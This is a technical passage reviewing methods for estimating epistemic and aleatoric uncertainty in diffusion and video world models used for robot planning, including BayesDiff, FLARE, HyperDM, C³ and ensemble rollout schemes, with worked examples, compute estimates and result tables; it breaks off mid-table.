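Developers train a diffusion model by adding noise to real images. At noise level $t$, the image $x_0$ becomes

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ rises from 1 to $T$. A network $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$, the denoiser, learns to predict $\varepsilon$ by minimising the squared error. In a world model, the denoiser also receives the history and the planned actions.

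Generating an image reverses the process:

1. Draw an image $x_T$ that consists only of Gaussian noise.
2. Predict the noise in it and compute a slightly cleaner image, $x_{t-1} = a_t x_t - b_t\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \eta_t$.
3. Repeat the second step until $x_0$ remains.

The developer chooses a schedule in advance that sets $a_t$, $b_t$ and the variance $\sigma_t^2$ of the fresh noise $\eta_t$. Deterministic samplers such as DDIM use other values of $a_t$ and $b_t$ and leave out $\eta_t$, so $x_T$ alone determines the image. They often need only about 50 steps.

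### Varied samples and uncertain weights

Samples from one set of weights show only the randomness that those weights represent. As in the earlier mug examples, the samples can vary widely even where more training data would not improve the model, and can be identical where the model has had too little data to predict accurately.

Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, use the law of total covariance to separate the two kinds of uncertainty for one denoising step:

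$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) = \underbrace{\sigma_t^2 I}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{b_t^2\,\mathrm{Cov}_\theta\big(\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The aleatoric term is just the noise that the sampler adds, so it is the same for every mug. With a deterministic sampler the term is zero, but the lift is as random as before because all the randomness now comes from $x_T$. The split for one step therefore does not measure how random the lift is.

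One can isolate the effect of the weights by fixing $x_T$ and every $\eta_t$, generating the image again with other plausible weights, and comparing the results. But this comparison can overstate epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two settings of the weights both make the mug slip for half of all noise draws, but for opposite halves. They disagree on every draw, even though both give a 0.5 chance of slipping.

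A stricter procedure averages many samples for each setting of the weights and compares only the averages, which corresponds to the epistemic term in the variance formula for predictions. It needs many more samples, because chance adds a variance of $0.25/N$ when each average comes from $N$ videos of the well-studied mug. With 100 videos per setting, the averages would have a standard deviation of 0.05 even if all the settings agreed.

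### Last-layer posteriors on the denoiser

Kou, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *BayesDiff*, fit a Laplace approximation to the denoiser's last layer and keep only its diagonal. This gives a variance for each pixel of the predicted noise, which they carry from step to step:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x_{t-1}) = a_t^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_t) - 2a_t b_t\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_t,\varepsilon_t) + b_t^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_t) + \sigma_t^2.$$

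The last term is the sampler's noise. It disappears with DDIM, but with a random sampler the result mixes both kinds of uncertainty.

With either sampler, BayesDiff still draws a new error at every step, as if the model's weights changed each time, even though a real gap in knowledge persists through all the steps. Ignoring the factors $a_t$ and $b_t$, 50 independent errors of size 1 add up to about 7, while the same error repeated 50 times adds up to 50.

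Wan, Qu and Liu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Diffusion for Reliable 3D Molecular Graph Generation*, study how such errors affect the samples. They added noise to real molecules up to a chosen level and had the denoiser remove it. The molecules got worse as the number of denoising steps increased. They attribute this to the denoiser's uncertainty, which they estimate with dropout, and adjust the sampler to compensate. However, their definition of epistemic uncertainty includes noise in the training data, so the result does not isolate uncertainty due to lack of knowledge.

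In *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same last-layer posterior but leave the sampler unchanged. They draw five settings of the weights, keep each one for all 50 sampling steps, and start every run from the same noise. They compare the images' features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, because comparing pixels mostly detected cluttered backgrounds. The uncertainty is the entropy of a Gaussian fitted to these features.

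This method varies only about 14,000 of 421 million weights in one main model and 18,000 of 500 million in the other, less than 0.005% of each. In a third model, it varies 0.9% of the weights.

To test the method, Jazbec and colleagues generated 12,000 images of ImageNet classes and kept the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty. They scored each selection with the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much a group of generated images differs from a group of real ones, so lower is better.

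| Selection | Model for 128-pixel images | Model for 256-pixel images |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.31 | 9.46 |
| BayesDiff | 11.20 | 9.16 |
| Generative uncertainty | 10.14 | 7.89 |
| Realism score | 9.76 | 8.24 |

In their own, larger test on the 256-pixel model, Kou and colleagues had measured a somewhat bigger gain for BayesDiff, from 7.24 to 6.81.

The realism score measures how close an image's features lie to those of real images, without using uncertain weights. It did about as well as generative uncertainty. Combining the two gave better distances than either alone (9.54 and 7.60), so the uncertain weights seem to contribute some information of their own. But images score well on this test if they look right, and a video in which the mug stays in the gripper can look flawless and still be a wrong prediction.

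### Separate conditioning layers

*Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks* (Berry, Brando and Meger, 2024) introduces DECU, an ensemble built from a pretrained image generator. Its five members share the generator's frozen weights, but each trains its own copy of the layer that turns a class label, such as "bullfrog", into numbers for the denoiser. That layer has 512,000 of the model's 456 million weights. Each member needs 87% less training than a full model, but still took seven days to train on one A100 accelerator.

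To generate images, one randomly chosen member removes noise down to a branch point. All five then continue separately from the same partly cleaned image. If $\mu_i$ is member $i$'s result just after the branch, the measure of disagreement is

$$\hat I = -\frac15\sum_{i=1}^5 \ln\Big(\frac15\sum_{j=1}^5 e^{-\lVert \mu_i-\mu_j\rVert^2}\Big).$$

The measure is zero if the members agree and approaches $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ as they move apart. Berry and colleagues present it as an estimate of mutual information, but with their deterministic sampler, the exact mutual information would be $\ln 5$ as soon as all five results differed by any amount. The intermediate values therefore depend on the units of distance, so they are suitable for ranking but not for setting a bound.

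The test varied the number of training images per class. Each member trained on one image per class for 100 ImageNet classes, ten for another 100, a hundred for another 100, and all of the roughly 1,300 for the remaining 700. Average disagreement fell as the number of images grew. The similarity of the members' images also depended on when the members branched. When they branched at the very start, average similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical, was 0.36 for single-image classes and 0.51 for classes with all their images. When they branched for only the last quarter of the process, the averages were 0.92 and 0.94, so little of the difference remained.

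All members share the denoiser, so this experiment simulates ignorance of what a label refers to, not of how objects look or behave. The equivalent in a world model would be separate copies of the layer that encodes the robot's commands. Like Bayesian adapters, these copies would not capture the uncertainty that comes from pretraining.

### Generated weights

Chan, Molina and Metzler (2024), in *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model*, let all the weights vary. Their system, HyperDM, trains a hypernetwork, a second network that turns eight random numbers into a complete set of weights for the denoiser. Training uses the ordinary denoising loss and updates only the hypernetwork. For each input, they draw 10 sets of weights and generate 100 samples with each. The variance between the 10 averages estimates epistemic uncertainty, and the average variance within each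 group of 100 estimates aleatoric uncertainty.

As with an epinet that has no prior network, nothing in this loss prevents the hypernetwork from producing the same weights for every $z$. Chan and colleagues argue that the weights don't collapse because many settings fit the data. This explains why the weights could vary, but not why training would keep them varied.

Their artificial test used noisy points on a sine curve, with noise of known size. The aleatoric estimates were 0.02, 0.05, 0.21 and 0.64 for true variances of 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.64. No true value exists for the epistemic part, so they checked whether it fell as the training set grew, and compared it with a Bayesian neural network trained on the same points:

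| Training points | Epistemic variance, HyperDM | Epistemic variance, Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00019 | 0.091 |
| 200 | 0.000022 | 0.071 |
| 400 | 0.000012 | 0.050 |
| 800 | 0.0000018 | 0.012 |

Both columns fall as they should, but they differ by factors of about 470 to 6,600. At 100 points, HyperDM was less accurate but had a much smaller epistemic variance. HyperDM's last value is also no larger than chance would produce, because averages of 10,000 samples, each with a variance of 0.01 to 0.02, have a variance of 0.000001 to 0.000002 even if the weights are identical.

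On real data, HyperDM's images were about as accurate as those of ten separately trained diffusion models, and training took 49 minutes instead of 441. For a medical scan with artificial metal implants along the spine, both methods highlighted the implants, while dropout did not. For a temperature map with a false hot spot over Canada, HyperDM isolated the spot better than the ensemble did, though the spot's uncertainty was too low with four or fewer sets of weights. The scan and map results are encouraging, but each is a single example.

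### A random subnetwork across all layers

Gupta and colleagues avoid both the restriction to one layer and the second network. Their method, FLARE, dates from February 2026. It chooses a random subset of weights from the whole denoiser and fits a Laplace posterior with covariance $\Sigma_\theta$ to them. It then generates one image as usual and tracks how far uncertainty about those weights would have shifted it:

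$$\Sigma_{t-1} = a_t^2\,\Sigma_t + b_t^2\,J_t\,\Sigma_\theta\,J_t^\top, \qquad \Sigma_T = 0.$$

Here $J_t$ is the Jacobian of the predicted noise with respect to the chosen weights. The sampler's noise is fixed, so $\sigma_t^2$ does not appear.

Take an "image" with one pixel, a single uncertain weight with variance 0.04, and only two steps. Let $a_2 = a_1 = 1.25$, $b_2 = 0.6$, $b_1 = 0.75$, $J_2 = 1$ and $J_1 = 2$. Then

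$$\Sigma_1 = 1.25^2 \times 0 + 0.6^2 \times 1^2 \times 0.04 = 0.0144,$$

$$\Sigma_0 = 1.25^2 \times 0.0144 + 0.75^2 \times 2^2 \times 0.04 = 0.0225 + 0.09 = 0.1125.$$

The final pixel has an epistemic standard deviation of about 0.34.

This adds the two contributions as if they were independent, although the same weight causes both. Both errors push the pixel in the same direction, so their standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.3 add up to 0.45, a variance of 0.2025. Gupta and colleagues drop the cross-term between the two errors to keep the recursion simple. When they measured it on two of their small models, it changed the score by less than 0.03% in all 80 runs of each model, but nobody has checked it on a large one.

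The recursion also leaves out how the denoiser would respond to a shifted image. If the pixel values in the training data follow a standard Gaussian distribution, a perfect denoiser with this schedule multiplies an earlier shift by 0.8 at each step, whereas the recursion multiplies it by 1.25. Over hundreds of steps, this could considerably distort the size of the estimate.

Some of the evidence against last-layer posteriors is visual and comes from a small diffusion model that Gupta and colleagues trained on nine clusters of points arranged in a square grid. Such models sometimes generate points in the empty space between clusters. BayesDiff gave these points low uncertainty, and FLARE's recursion gave them even lower uncertainty when it used only the last layer. When the recursion used the random subset instead, their uncertainty was high enough for a threshold to remove most of them. BayesDiff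 also gave such points low uncertainty with a deterministic sampler, so the sampler's noise was not the only cause of the failure.

They also generated three kinds of time series and discarded the most uncertain half, or three quarters in the case of waves with rising frequency. A classifier then tried to tell the remaining series from real ones. The table gives the share of its advantage over guessing that disappeared:

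| Time series | BayesDiff | FLARE's recursion, last layer only | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sine waves | 13% | 47% | 93% |
| Waves with rising frequency | 42% | 59% | 74% |
| Decaying waves | 10% | −19% | 85% |

The paper's text gives FLARE 76% on the decaying waves instead of 85%. The last-layer version of FLARE beat BayesDiff on two of the three tasks, so part of BayesDiff's weakness comes from how it propagates the variance. The last two columns differ only in the choice of weights. On the waves with rising frequency, FLARE did better with 4,412 randomly chosen weights than with all 10,320 weights of the last layer.

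This is good evidence that earlier layers contain uncertainty that the last layer misses, but the largest of these networks had only 72,496 weights, and Gupta and colleagues leave images to future work. They prove that the error from using a random subset of the weights shrinks as the subset grows, but the theorem requires at least as many sampled weights as training examples times outputs. For the waves with rising frequency, that is 640,000 weights, about nine times as many as the entire network has. In another experiment, the estimated covariance shrank steadily as the subset grew from 1% to 50% of the weights. An operator can therefore use the score for ranking, but its magnitude depends on the subset size the operator chose.

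### Compute on a billion-parameter denoiser

Suppose the denoiser has one billion parameters, a predicted image has 256 tokens, and the sampler takes 50 steps. On the accelerator from the ensemble example, one pass takes about 1.3 milliseconds. In the table, FLARE is assumed to use 10% of the weights and a posterior compressed to 20 directions. Each direction needs a forward and a backward pass at every step.

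| Method | Preparation | Passes per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | None | 50 | 0.06 s |
| BayesDiff, updating the variance at some steps only | Last-layer curvature | Up to 100 | 0.13 s |
| Generative uncertainty, one extra draw of 25 steps | Last-layer curvature | 75 | 0.10 s |
| Generative uncertainty, five extra draws | Last-layer curvature | 300 | 0.38 s |
| DECU, branching at the start | Five short training runs | 250 | 0.32 s |
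| FLARE | Curvature over 100 million weights | About 3,050 | 3.9 s |
| HyperDM, 10 sets of weights with 100 samples each | Training a hypernetwork | 50,000 | 64 s |

Preparing the last-layer methods takes little compute. Jazbec and colleagues computed the curvature using 1–2% of the training images. Training all five DECU members would take about two thirds of a full training run, if the published saving carries over. For FLARE, a full covariance over 100 million weights would fill 40 petabytes, while 20 directions fit in 8 gigabytes. HyperDM scales worst because its hypernetwork needs an output for every weight of the denoiser. Even if the layer before those outputs had only eight units, the hypernetwork would have more than eight billion weights.

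The times are not quite comparable, because HyperDM's 1,000 samples describe the whole range of outcomes for an action, whereas generative uncertainty and FLARE describe one image from one draw of noise. A planner needs a value for the action, and averaging generative uncertainty over 20 noise draws to get one would take 6,000 passes, or almost 8 seconds.

A decision with 9,000 rollouts of five images each would take 48 minutes on one accelerator with ordinary sampling. At their fastest settings, generative uncertainty would raise this to 72 minutes and HyperDM to 33 days. The methods fast enough for a planner are thus the ones that vary the fewest weights, and Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that these miss the most uncertainty.

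## Confidence estimates for video world models

Most work on confidence estimates for large video models keeps the weights fixed. Some researchers train a small network to predict the video model's errors, and others measure how much its videos differ from one another.

### Why video is difficult

A video model has far more outputs than a classifier. Vista, a public driving model, predicts 25 frames of 576 by 1,024 pixels, or about 44 million colour values. Even the compressed form of this video has 921,600 numbers, and the covariance matrix of their errors would have about 850 billion entries.

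Many videos can be equally acceptable predictions. If coffee spills to the left in a generated video and to the right in the recording, thousands of pixels are wrong, but the prediction that it spills is correct. An error about whether a mug slips behind the gripper, however, may change only a few pixels.

A convincing video does not guarantee a correct prediction. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that video models hallucinate, for example by showing objects that appear from nowhere or deform in impossible ways. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated arm that had to reach a target. One model generated a sharp video of the arm succeeding with an action that actually failed. Another generated a blurred, ghosted arm but led the planner to the best available action. Across the paper's tasks,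 visual quality did not indicate which decisions were good.

### C³

Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, proposed C³, which generates a video and a map of confidence together:

1. A pretrained encoder compresses each frame into a grid of patches, with several numbers per patch.
2. The video model predicts these numbers for future frames from the first frame and the robot's actions.
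3. A small transformer, the probe, reads the features in the video model's second-to-last layer, together with the actions and the noise level. It returns a confidence $\hat q$ between 0 and 1 for each number.

The confidence is the estimated probability that the number is accurate, meaning that $|\hat x - x^*| \le \varepsilon$, where $\hat x$ is the prediction, $x^*$ the true value and $\varepsilon$ a threshold. The three variants of C³ treat the threshold differently:

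| Variant | Output for each number | Correlation of confidence with error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-scale | Probability that the error is below one fixed threshold | −0.373 |
| Continuous-scale | Probability that the error is below a threshold chosen at run time | −0.172 |
| Multi-class | Probability of each of several error ranges | −0.130 |

All variants train with a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. An example is the Brier score, $(\hat q - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for an accurate number and 0 otherwise. If the true probability is $p$, the expected score is

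$$p(1-\hat q)^2 + (1-p)\hat q^2,$$

which has its minimum at $\hat q = p$. For $p = 0.7$, a confidence of 0.7 scores 0.21, while 0.5 scores 0.25 and 1 scores 0.30. Neither false certainty nor excessive caution lowers the loss.

Generating a complete video for every training example would take too much compute, so Mei and colleagues measure the error in a single denoising step and rescale the threshold to match. A stop-gradient prevents the probe's loss from changing the video model.

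The confidence values have the same layout as the compressed video, but the decoder would turn them into a meaningless picture because it has only learned to decode images. To make a heat map, C³ encodes solid red, green and blue frames, interpolates between their codes according to the confidence at each position, and decodes the result.

### Calibration and correlation with error

Mei and colleagues tested C³ on two sets of real robot recordings, Bridge and DROID. Bridge uses a small arm in 24 environments, while DROID uses a different arm and three cameras. Their video model has 49 layers with a width of 512, which would normally mean about 150 million weights, making it much smaller than Cosmos 3 or Dianjing.

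All three variants had low calibration errors on Bridge. On DROID, the continuous-scale variant's confidence was off by 7 percentage points on average and by 17 in the worst group. But well-calibrated confidence can still be uninformative. If 80% of patches are accurate, a probe that always returns 0.8 is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish a reliable patch from a hallucinated one.

The correlations between confidence and error are weak. Squaring them suggests that confidence accounts for about 14%, 3% and 2% of the variation in the ranking of errors. The multi-class variant's confidence at first rose with the error, because few training patches had large errors. The correlation of −0.130 comes from a second analysis limited to error ranges below 0.2. On DROID, the continuous-scale variant had a correlation of −0.149.

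The comparison also included an "ensemble", which was actually a single model that generated several videos from different noise. The variance of those videos had a correlation of 0.42 with the error, slightly stronger than C³'s −0.36, which is negative because C³ measures confidence rather than uncertainty. C³ has the advantage of needing only one video.

To test unfamiliar conditions, Mei and colleagues recorded 50 trajectories on a real robot arm, ten for each of five changes: new background objects, coloured lighting, more clutter, unfamiliar target objects, and items such as a towel attached to the gripper. The heat maps showed low confidence around many of the hallucinations, and calibration was only slightly worse than under normal conditions. These results are encouraging, but calibration is theoretically guaranteed only on the training distribution. The test also does not show what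 share of unfamiliar scenes a fixed threshold would catch.

A planner would also need to combine the confidences of individual patches. If 20 patches around the mug each have a confidence of 0.95, the chance that all are accurate is 0.36 if their errors are independent, but 0.95 if they always fail together. C³ does not predict which figure is closer to the truth.

### Both kinds of uncertainty in one number

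A network that learns to predict errors learns epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty together. Let $y$ be 1 if the mug really stays in the gripper and $\hat y$ be 1 if it stays in the generated video. For one set of weights, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y - y)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(\hat y) + \mathrm{Var}(y) + \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat y] - \mathbb{E}[y]\big)^2.$$

A perfect model of the well-studied slippery mug generates a slip half the time, and the real mug slips half the time. The error is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.5, although the model has nothing left to learn. A good error predictor should therefore output low confidence.

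Now suppose that the unknown coating is slick and the model always generates a successful lift. The error is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, all of it from lack of knowledge. But the probe's training data contained no such error. If the video model's features for the new mug resemble those for a familiar mug that never slips, the probe will return the same high confidence for both. C³ therefore estimates total uncertainty by extrapolating from errors on the training data. Those errors are probably smaller than errors on new data, because the video model was trained on the same examples.

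In *ConfAL-WM*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a larger world model, the 2.33-billion-parameter EnerVerse-AC. They froze the model and trained a probe with 8.2 million parameters, about 0.35% as many. The rank correlation between predicted risk and error was 0.54 for patches, 0.59 for frames and 0.60 for whole tasks. However, the 5% of patches with the highest predicted risk overlapped only partly with the 5% that had the largest errors. The overlap score was 0.13, which means that roughly 23% of the flagged patches were among the worst, compared with 5% for random choice.

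Liu and colleagues call this an ordinal signal, suitable for ranking. They used it to give harder tasks a larger share of the training data, which beat the other selection methods on seven of nine quality measures. They had first trained the probe on 6,248 recordings from the new domain, so these results do not show how it would perform in a domain with no collected data.

### S-QUBED

C³ followed an earlier method for models that generate videos from text. Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025), in *How Confident are Video Models?*, proposed S-QUBED, which needs no access to the model's weights or features:

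1. A language model writes ten more detailed versions of the user's prompt. "A cat doing something" might become "a cat eating on a couch".
2. The video model generates ten videos from each detailed prompt, 100 in total.
3. Other pretrained networks turn the prompts and videos into vectors of length one. S-QUBED fits a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere, to the detailed prompts and to each group of ten videos, and computes the entropies.

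With $\ell$ for the original prompt, $Z$ for a detailed prompt and $V$ for a video, the total is

$$h(V \mid \ell) = \underbrace{h(Z \mid \ell)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{h(V \mid Z)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The aleatoric part measures how vague the prompt is, and the epistemic part measures how much the videos vary once the prompt is specific. The sum of the two parts is the joint entropy of the detailed prompt and the video, which generally differs from the entropy of the video alone. For example, two wordings of the same scene increase the sum without making the videos more varied.

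The part labelled epistemic also includes aleatoric uncertainty. All the videos come from the same weights, so S-QUBED would count the random slips of the well-studied mug as lack of knowledge. It could also miss a real lack of knowledge. When Mei and colleagues asked for a video of "Jeff Einstein", the model showed Albert Einstein. If it did so every time, the videos would be similar and the estimated epistemic uncertainty would be low.

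The calibration test compares S-QUBED's uncertainty with the similarity between the generated videos and a real one, measured on CLIP features. CLIP similarity was significantly related to human rankings of uncertainty on ten test prompts, while three standard measures of visual quality were not. The main result is Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of task pairs that the two measures order the same way minus the share that they order oppositely. A useful uncertainty estimate should correlate negatively with accuracy.

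The experiments used about 40,000 videos from Cosmos-Predict2, an earlier NVIDIA model, with 100 videos for each of around 400 tasks. Total uncertainty was negatively correlated with accuracy on both datasets, at a confidence level of 99% on the first and 89.9% on the second. To test each kind of uncertainty (epistemic and aleatoric) separately, Mei and colleagues selected tasks on which the other kind was close to zero. Of the four resulting correlations, only the one for epistemic uncertainty on the first dataset passed the usual 95% level, at 98.3%. This is modest evidence that the estimates carry information about accuracy, and weaker evidence that the method separates the two kinds of uncertainty correctly.

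S-QUBED estimates uncertainty for a whole text-to-video task, such as "a robot lifts a mug". A planner needs an estimate for the outcome of one specific movement from one specific camera image. An operator could generate ten videos from a fixed image and movement, but this would remove the prompt stage, and the videos would differ only because of sampling noise.

### Variation across noise draws

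*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) uses that variation, which it calls epistemic uncertainty, as one of three warning signals in a 350-million-parameter world model similar to Dreamer 4. The second signal is how much the prediction keeps changing between denoising steps. For the third, Hansen and Wang decode the predicted features into an image, encode the image again and measure how much the new features differ from the predicted ones. The difference is large if the prediction looks unlike the training images. They divide all three signals by the amount of motion because busy scenes raise them.

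On 9,000 held-out sequences, all three signals rose with the error. Many of the tasks run in simulators where the state and the action largely determine the outcome. This leaves little aleatoric uncertainty, so variation between samples mostly reflects what the model has failed to learn. That would not hold for the well-studied example of a slippery mug, because samples would also vary with the randomness of the outcome itself.

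*EpicWorldModel* shows a different use of the same variation. Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026), in *EpicWorldModel*, train a world model that predicts features instead of pixels and can generate several futures for one sequence of actions. They call these samples an ensemble, though all come from one network. The planner minimises

$$\text{average squared distance to the goal} - \beta\, U,$$

where $U$ is the variance of the predicted features across noise draws, averaged over the features. With $\beta > 0$, uncertainty earns a bonus, the reverse of the penalty in MOPO.

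The bonus helps when the goal is out of sight. In a simulated kitchen, a robot had to find a fridge. When less than half of the fridge was visible at the start, the robot succeeded in 5 of 6 attempts with the bonus and 1 of 6 without. When the fridge was almost fully visible, the bonus reduced successes from 21 to 19 out of 22. In a large maze, the method reached the goal in 86% of attempts, compared with 64.5% for a deterministic model. Removing the bonus in a separate run lowered the success rate by about 6 percentage points, so predicting several futures instead of one accounted for much of the gain.

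Turning the camera would reveal where this particular fridge stands, but training the model on more kitchens would not. The uncertainty is therefore mostly aleatoric relative to the model's current inputs, even though the robot can reduce it. Feng and colleagues justify $U$ as a proxy for information gain, but their formula measures information about the sampling noise, whereas the mutual information used for epistemic uncertainty measures information about the weights.

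To use the bonus for safety, an operator would have to reverse its sign, but $U$ would still not detect a gap in knowledge if all the samples were alike.

### Searching the noise for bad outcomes

Random samples of a model's videos can miss a rare accident, just as a small ensemble can miss a rare hypothesis. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, search for the accident directly. Their sampler is deterministic, so they adjust the initial noise $\epsilon$ by gradient ascent to increase

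$$\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no}) + C_{\text{pla}}(\epsilon).$$

The probabilities come from a vision-language model that is asked whether the video shows a described event, such as spilling coffee beans. $C_{\text{pla}}$ penalises noise that a random draw would almost never produce. For example, the robot model has 57,600 noise values, so the length of the noise vector should stay close to $\sqrt{57{,}600} = 240$. Other terms penalise correlations and repeating patterns. Without these constraints, the search can produce accidents to which the model assigns almost no probability.

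The steered videos revealed 94% of 100 recorded robot arm failures, compared with 54% without steering. Seo and colleagues then fine-tuned a robot policy with less weight on demonstrations that failed under steering, and its success rate rose from 39% to 71%.

The search explores the randomness within one model but does not account for uncertainty about which model is right. A version of Vista that had not trained on collisions could not be steered into one. If the current weights represent every glossy coating as rubbery, the search will not find a slip on a slick coating. The search also shows only that an accident is possible under the model, not how probable it is, so it cannot establish that the probability is below a limit of 1 in 100. An operator could repeat the search with several plausible sets of weights, which would bring it closer to the Bayesian oracle's search for a cautious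 theory. Repeating it would add to the computing time, though, and current video models already take several minutes per video.

### No ensemble of large video world models

No one appears to have published an ensemble of separately trained large video world models, or a posterior over the weights of one. The closest large-scale work is on robot policies. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes an ensemble whose disagreement tracked task success better than six other scores, and proposes replacing the ensemble with a small variance head on a single policy.

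Nobody can measure how closely a method that uses less compute matches an ensemble of large video models without training that ensemble. The comparison would take less compute at the scale of C³, whose video model was trained on eight L40 accelerators. Training that model five separate times would show whether C³'s confidence falls where the five resulting models disagree.

Kim and colleagues avoid the model's own uncertainty and measure how well the training data cover the planner's actions. Their weight for an action is

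$$\alpha(x,a) = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_b(a \mid x)},$$

the planner's probability of choosing action $a$ in scene $x$ divided by its probability in the training data. If the planner always lifts the mug by its rim and the data contain that choice 1% of the time, the weight is 100. A certificate combines the weights with the model's error on held-out videos to estimate whether some fixed action could do better than the planner. In a simulated pushing task, decisions that passed fell short of the best action by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.38 for those that did not.

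This detects unfamiliar actions even when the generated videos all agree with each other. But if lifting a mug with a new coating looks like an ordinary lift, the estimated weight will also be ordinary.

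## Uncertainty over multi-step rollouts

A planner compares action sequences by where their rollouts end. Each prediction in a rollout is the input for the next, so errors accumulate and the uncertainty estimate has to grow with them. In an ensemble, this growth depends on which predictions each member receives as its next input.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a world model adds an error of size $\delta$ at every step, always in the same direction, and the dynamics multiply the existing error by $L$ from one step to the next. After $H$ steps the error is

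$$e_H = \delta\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}).$$

Suppose a model adds an error $\delta$ of 1 mm at every step, always in the same direction, and the system multiplies the existing error by $L$ at each step. If $L$ is 1, the prediction is 100 mm off after 100 steps. In an unstable system with $L = 1.02$, the error reaches 312 mm, while in a self-correcting one with $L = 0.9$ it never exceeds 10 mm. As in the denoising steps of a diffusion model, independent errors partly cancel, while a gap in the model's knowledge tends to cause a similar error at every step. Epistemic uncertainty therefore usually has to grow faster over a rollout than aleatoric uncertainty.

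Training a model on its own multi-step predictions can reduce how quickly errors accumulate. Li, Krause and Hutter trained the Robotic World Model (RWM), a recurrent model of the four-legged robot ANYmal D, this way. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) rebuilt RWM and compared this method with training in which the model always receives the true previous state. On ten episodes that neither version had seen, the version trained on true states had 5.9 times the error of the other after 368 steps and did worse in every episode. It was slightly better at predicting a single step.

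### Three ways to roll out an ensemble

Take an ensemble of two members that predict how far a mug slides through the gripper's fingers. One member predicts 1 mm per step and the other 3 mm, while the real mug slides 4 mm per step. The ensemble's average prediction is 2 mm per step, so its error is 2, 4 and 6 mm after one, two and three steps. The spread, measured as a standard deviation, depends on the rollout scheme:

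| Step | Error | Spread if members follow their own predictions | Spread if a member is drawn at each step | Spread if all receive the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 mm | 1 mm | 1 mm | 1 mm |
| 2 | 4 mm | 2 mm | 1.4 mm | 1 mm |
| 3 | 6 mm | 3 mm | 1.7 mm | 1 mm |

If each member follows its own predictions, they reach 1 and 3 mm, then 2 and 6 mm, then 3 and 9 mm. The spread is always half the error, so doubling the spread makes it match the error at every step.

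If both members receive the ensemble mean, they start the second step from 2 mm and predict 3 and 5 mm. They start the third from 4 mm and predict 5 and 7 mm. Averaging removes the disagreement from each step before the next begins, so the spread stays at 1 mm while the error grows.

Drawing a member at random for each step gives eight equally likely sequences of draws, which end between 3 and 9 mm. This scheme goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* by Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018). Their ensembles matched methods without a world model on several control tasks, with far less data.

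Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, object that redrawing makes the simulated world too random. The real mug slides by exactly 4 mm every time, yet the simulated outcomes vary by 1.7 mm. But 1.7 mm understates the epistemic uncertainty, because redrawing, like BayesDiff, treats a persistent error as independent at each step.

As with epinets, separate rollouts remove most of the saving from a shared trunk. With five heads, a five-step rollout takes 21 passes through the trunk instead of 5.

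### The spread of RWM-U

Li, Krause and Hutter extended RWM to RWM-U in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025). RWM-U has one recurrent trunk and five heads, which predict the robot's next state 50 times per second. The state is 45 numbers, such as joint positions and velocities. A policy learns inside this model, and the code subtracts the heads' spread from the reward, as in MOPO. Li, Krause and Hutter describe the spread as closely following the trend of the prediction error, and in later versions of the paper they also say that uncertainty propagates effectively over long horizons.

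In November 2026, Singh tested these claims on the released model and on newly trained ones. The released data contain ten 20-second episodes, enough for 20 separate trajectories with 368 forecast steps each.

The spread ranked errors well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, the length of RWM-U's rollouts for policy learning. A simple step counter would also correlate with the errors, because they grow with time, but the spread did better. On 70 shorter trajectories, the spread had a linear correlation of 0.68 with the error, compared with 0.40 for the size of the model's predicted movement, which takes no extra computation.

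Part of this success comes from distinguishing difficult trajectories from easy ones. When Singh controlled for step number and each trajectory's overall difficulty, the linear correlation at 100 steps was about 0.39. The spread is therefore a better predictor of which rollouts will go wrong than of when they will.

The spread was far too small. With a correct Gaussian estimate, 68% of errors fall within one standard deviation, but over 100 steps only 4.6% did. The average error was 33 times the average spread, compared with 0.8 times for a correct Gaussian.

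One reason is that the released evaluation code feeds the ensemble mean to all five heads. When each head was fed its own predictions instead, coverage rose to 33%. For policy learning, RWM-U uses one ensemble member per simulated robot, an arrangement Singh did not test.

The spread was already too small after one step, before any error could accumulate. The five heads have little room to disagree, because 89% of each member's parameters belong to the shared trunk. Singh therefore also trained five complete models separately:

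| Ensemble | Squared error relative to what the spread implies, 1 step | Coverage, 1 step | Coverage, 100 steps, mean fed back | Coverage, 100 steps, separate rollouts |
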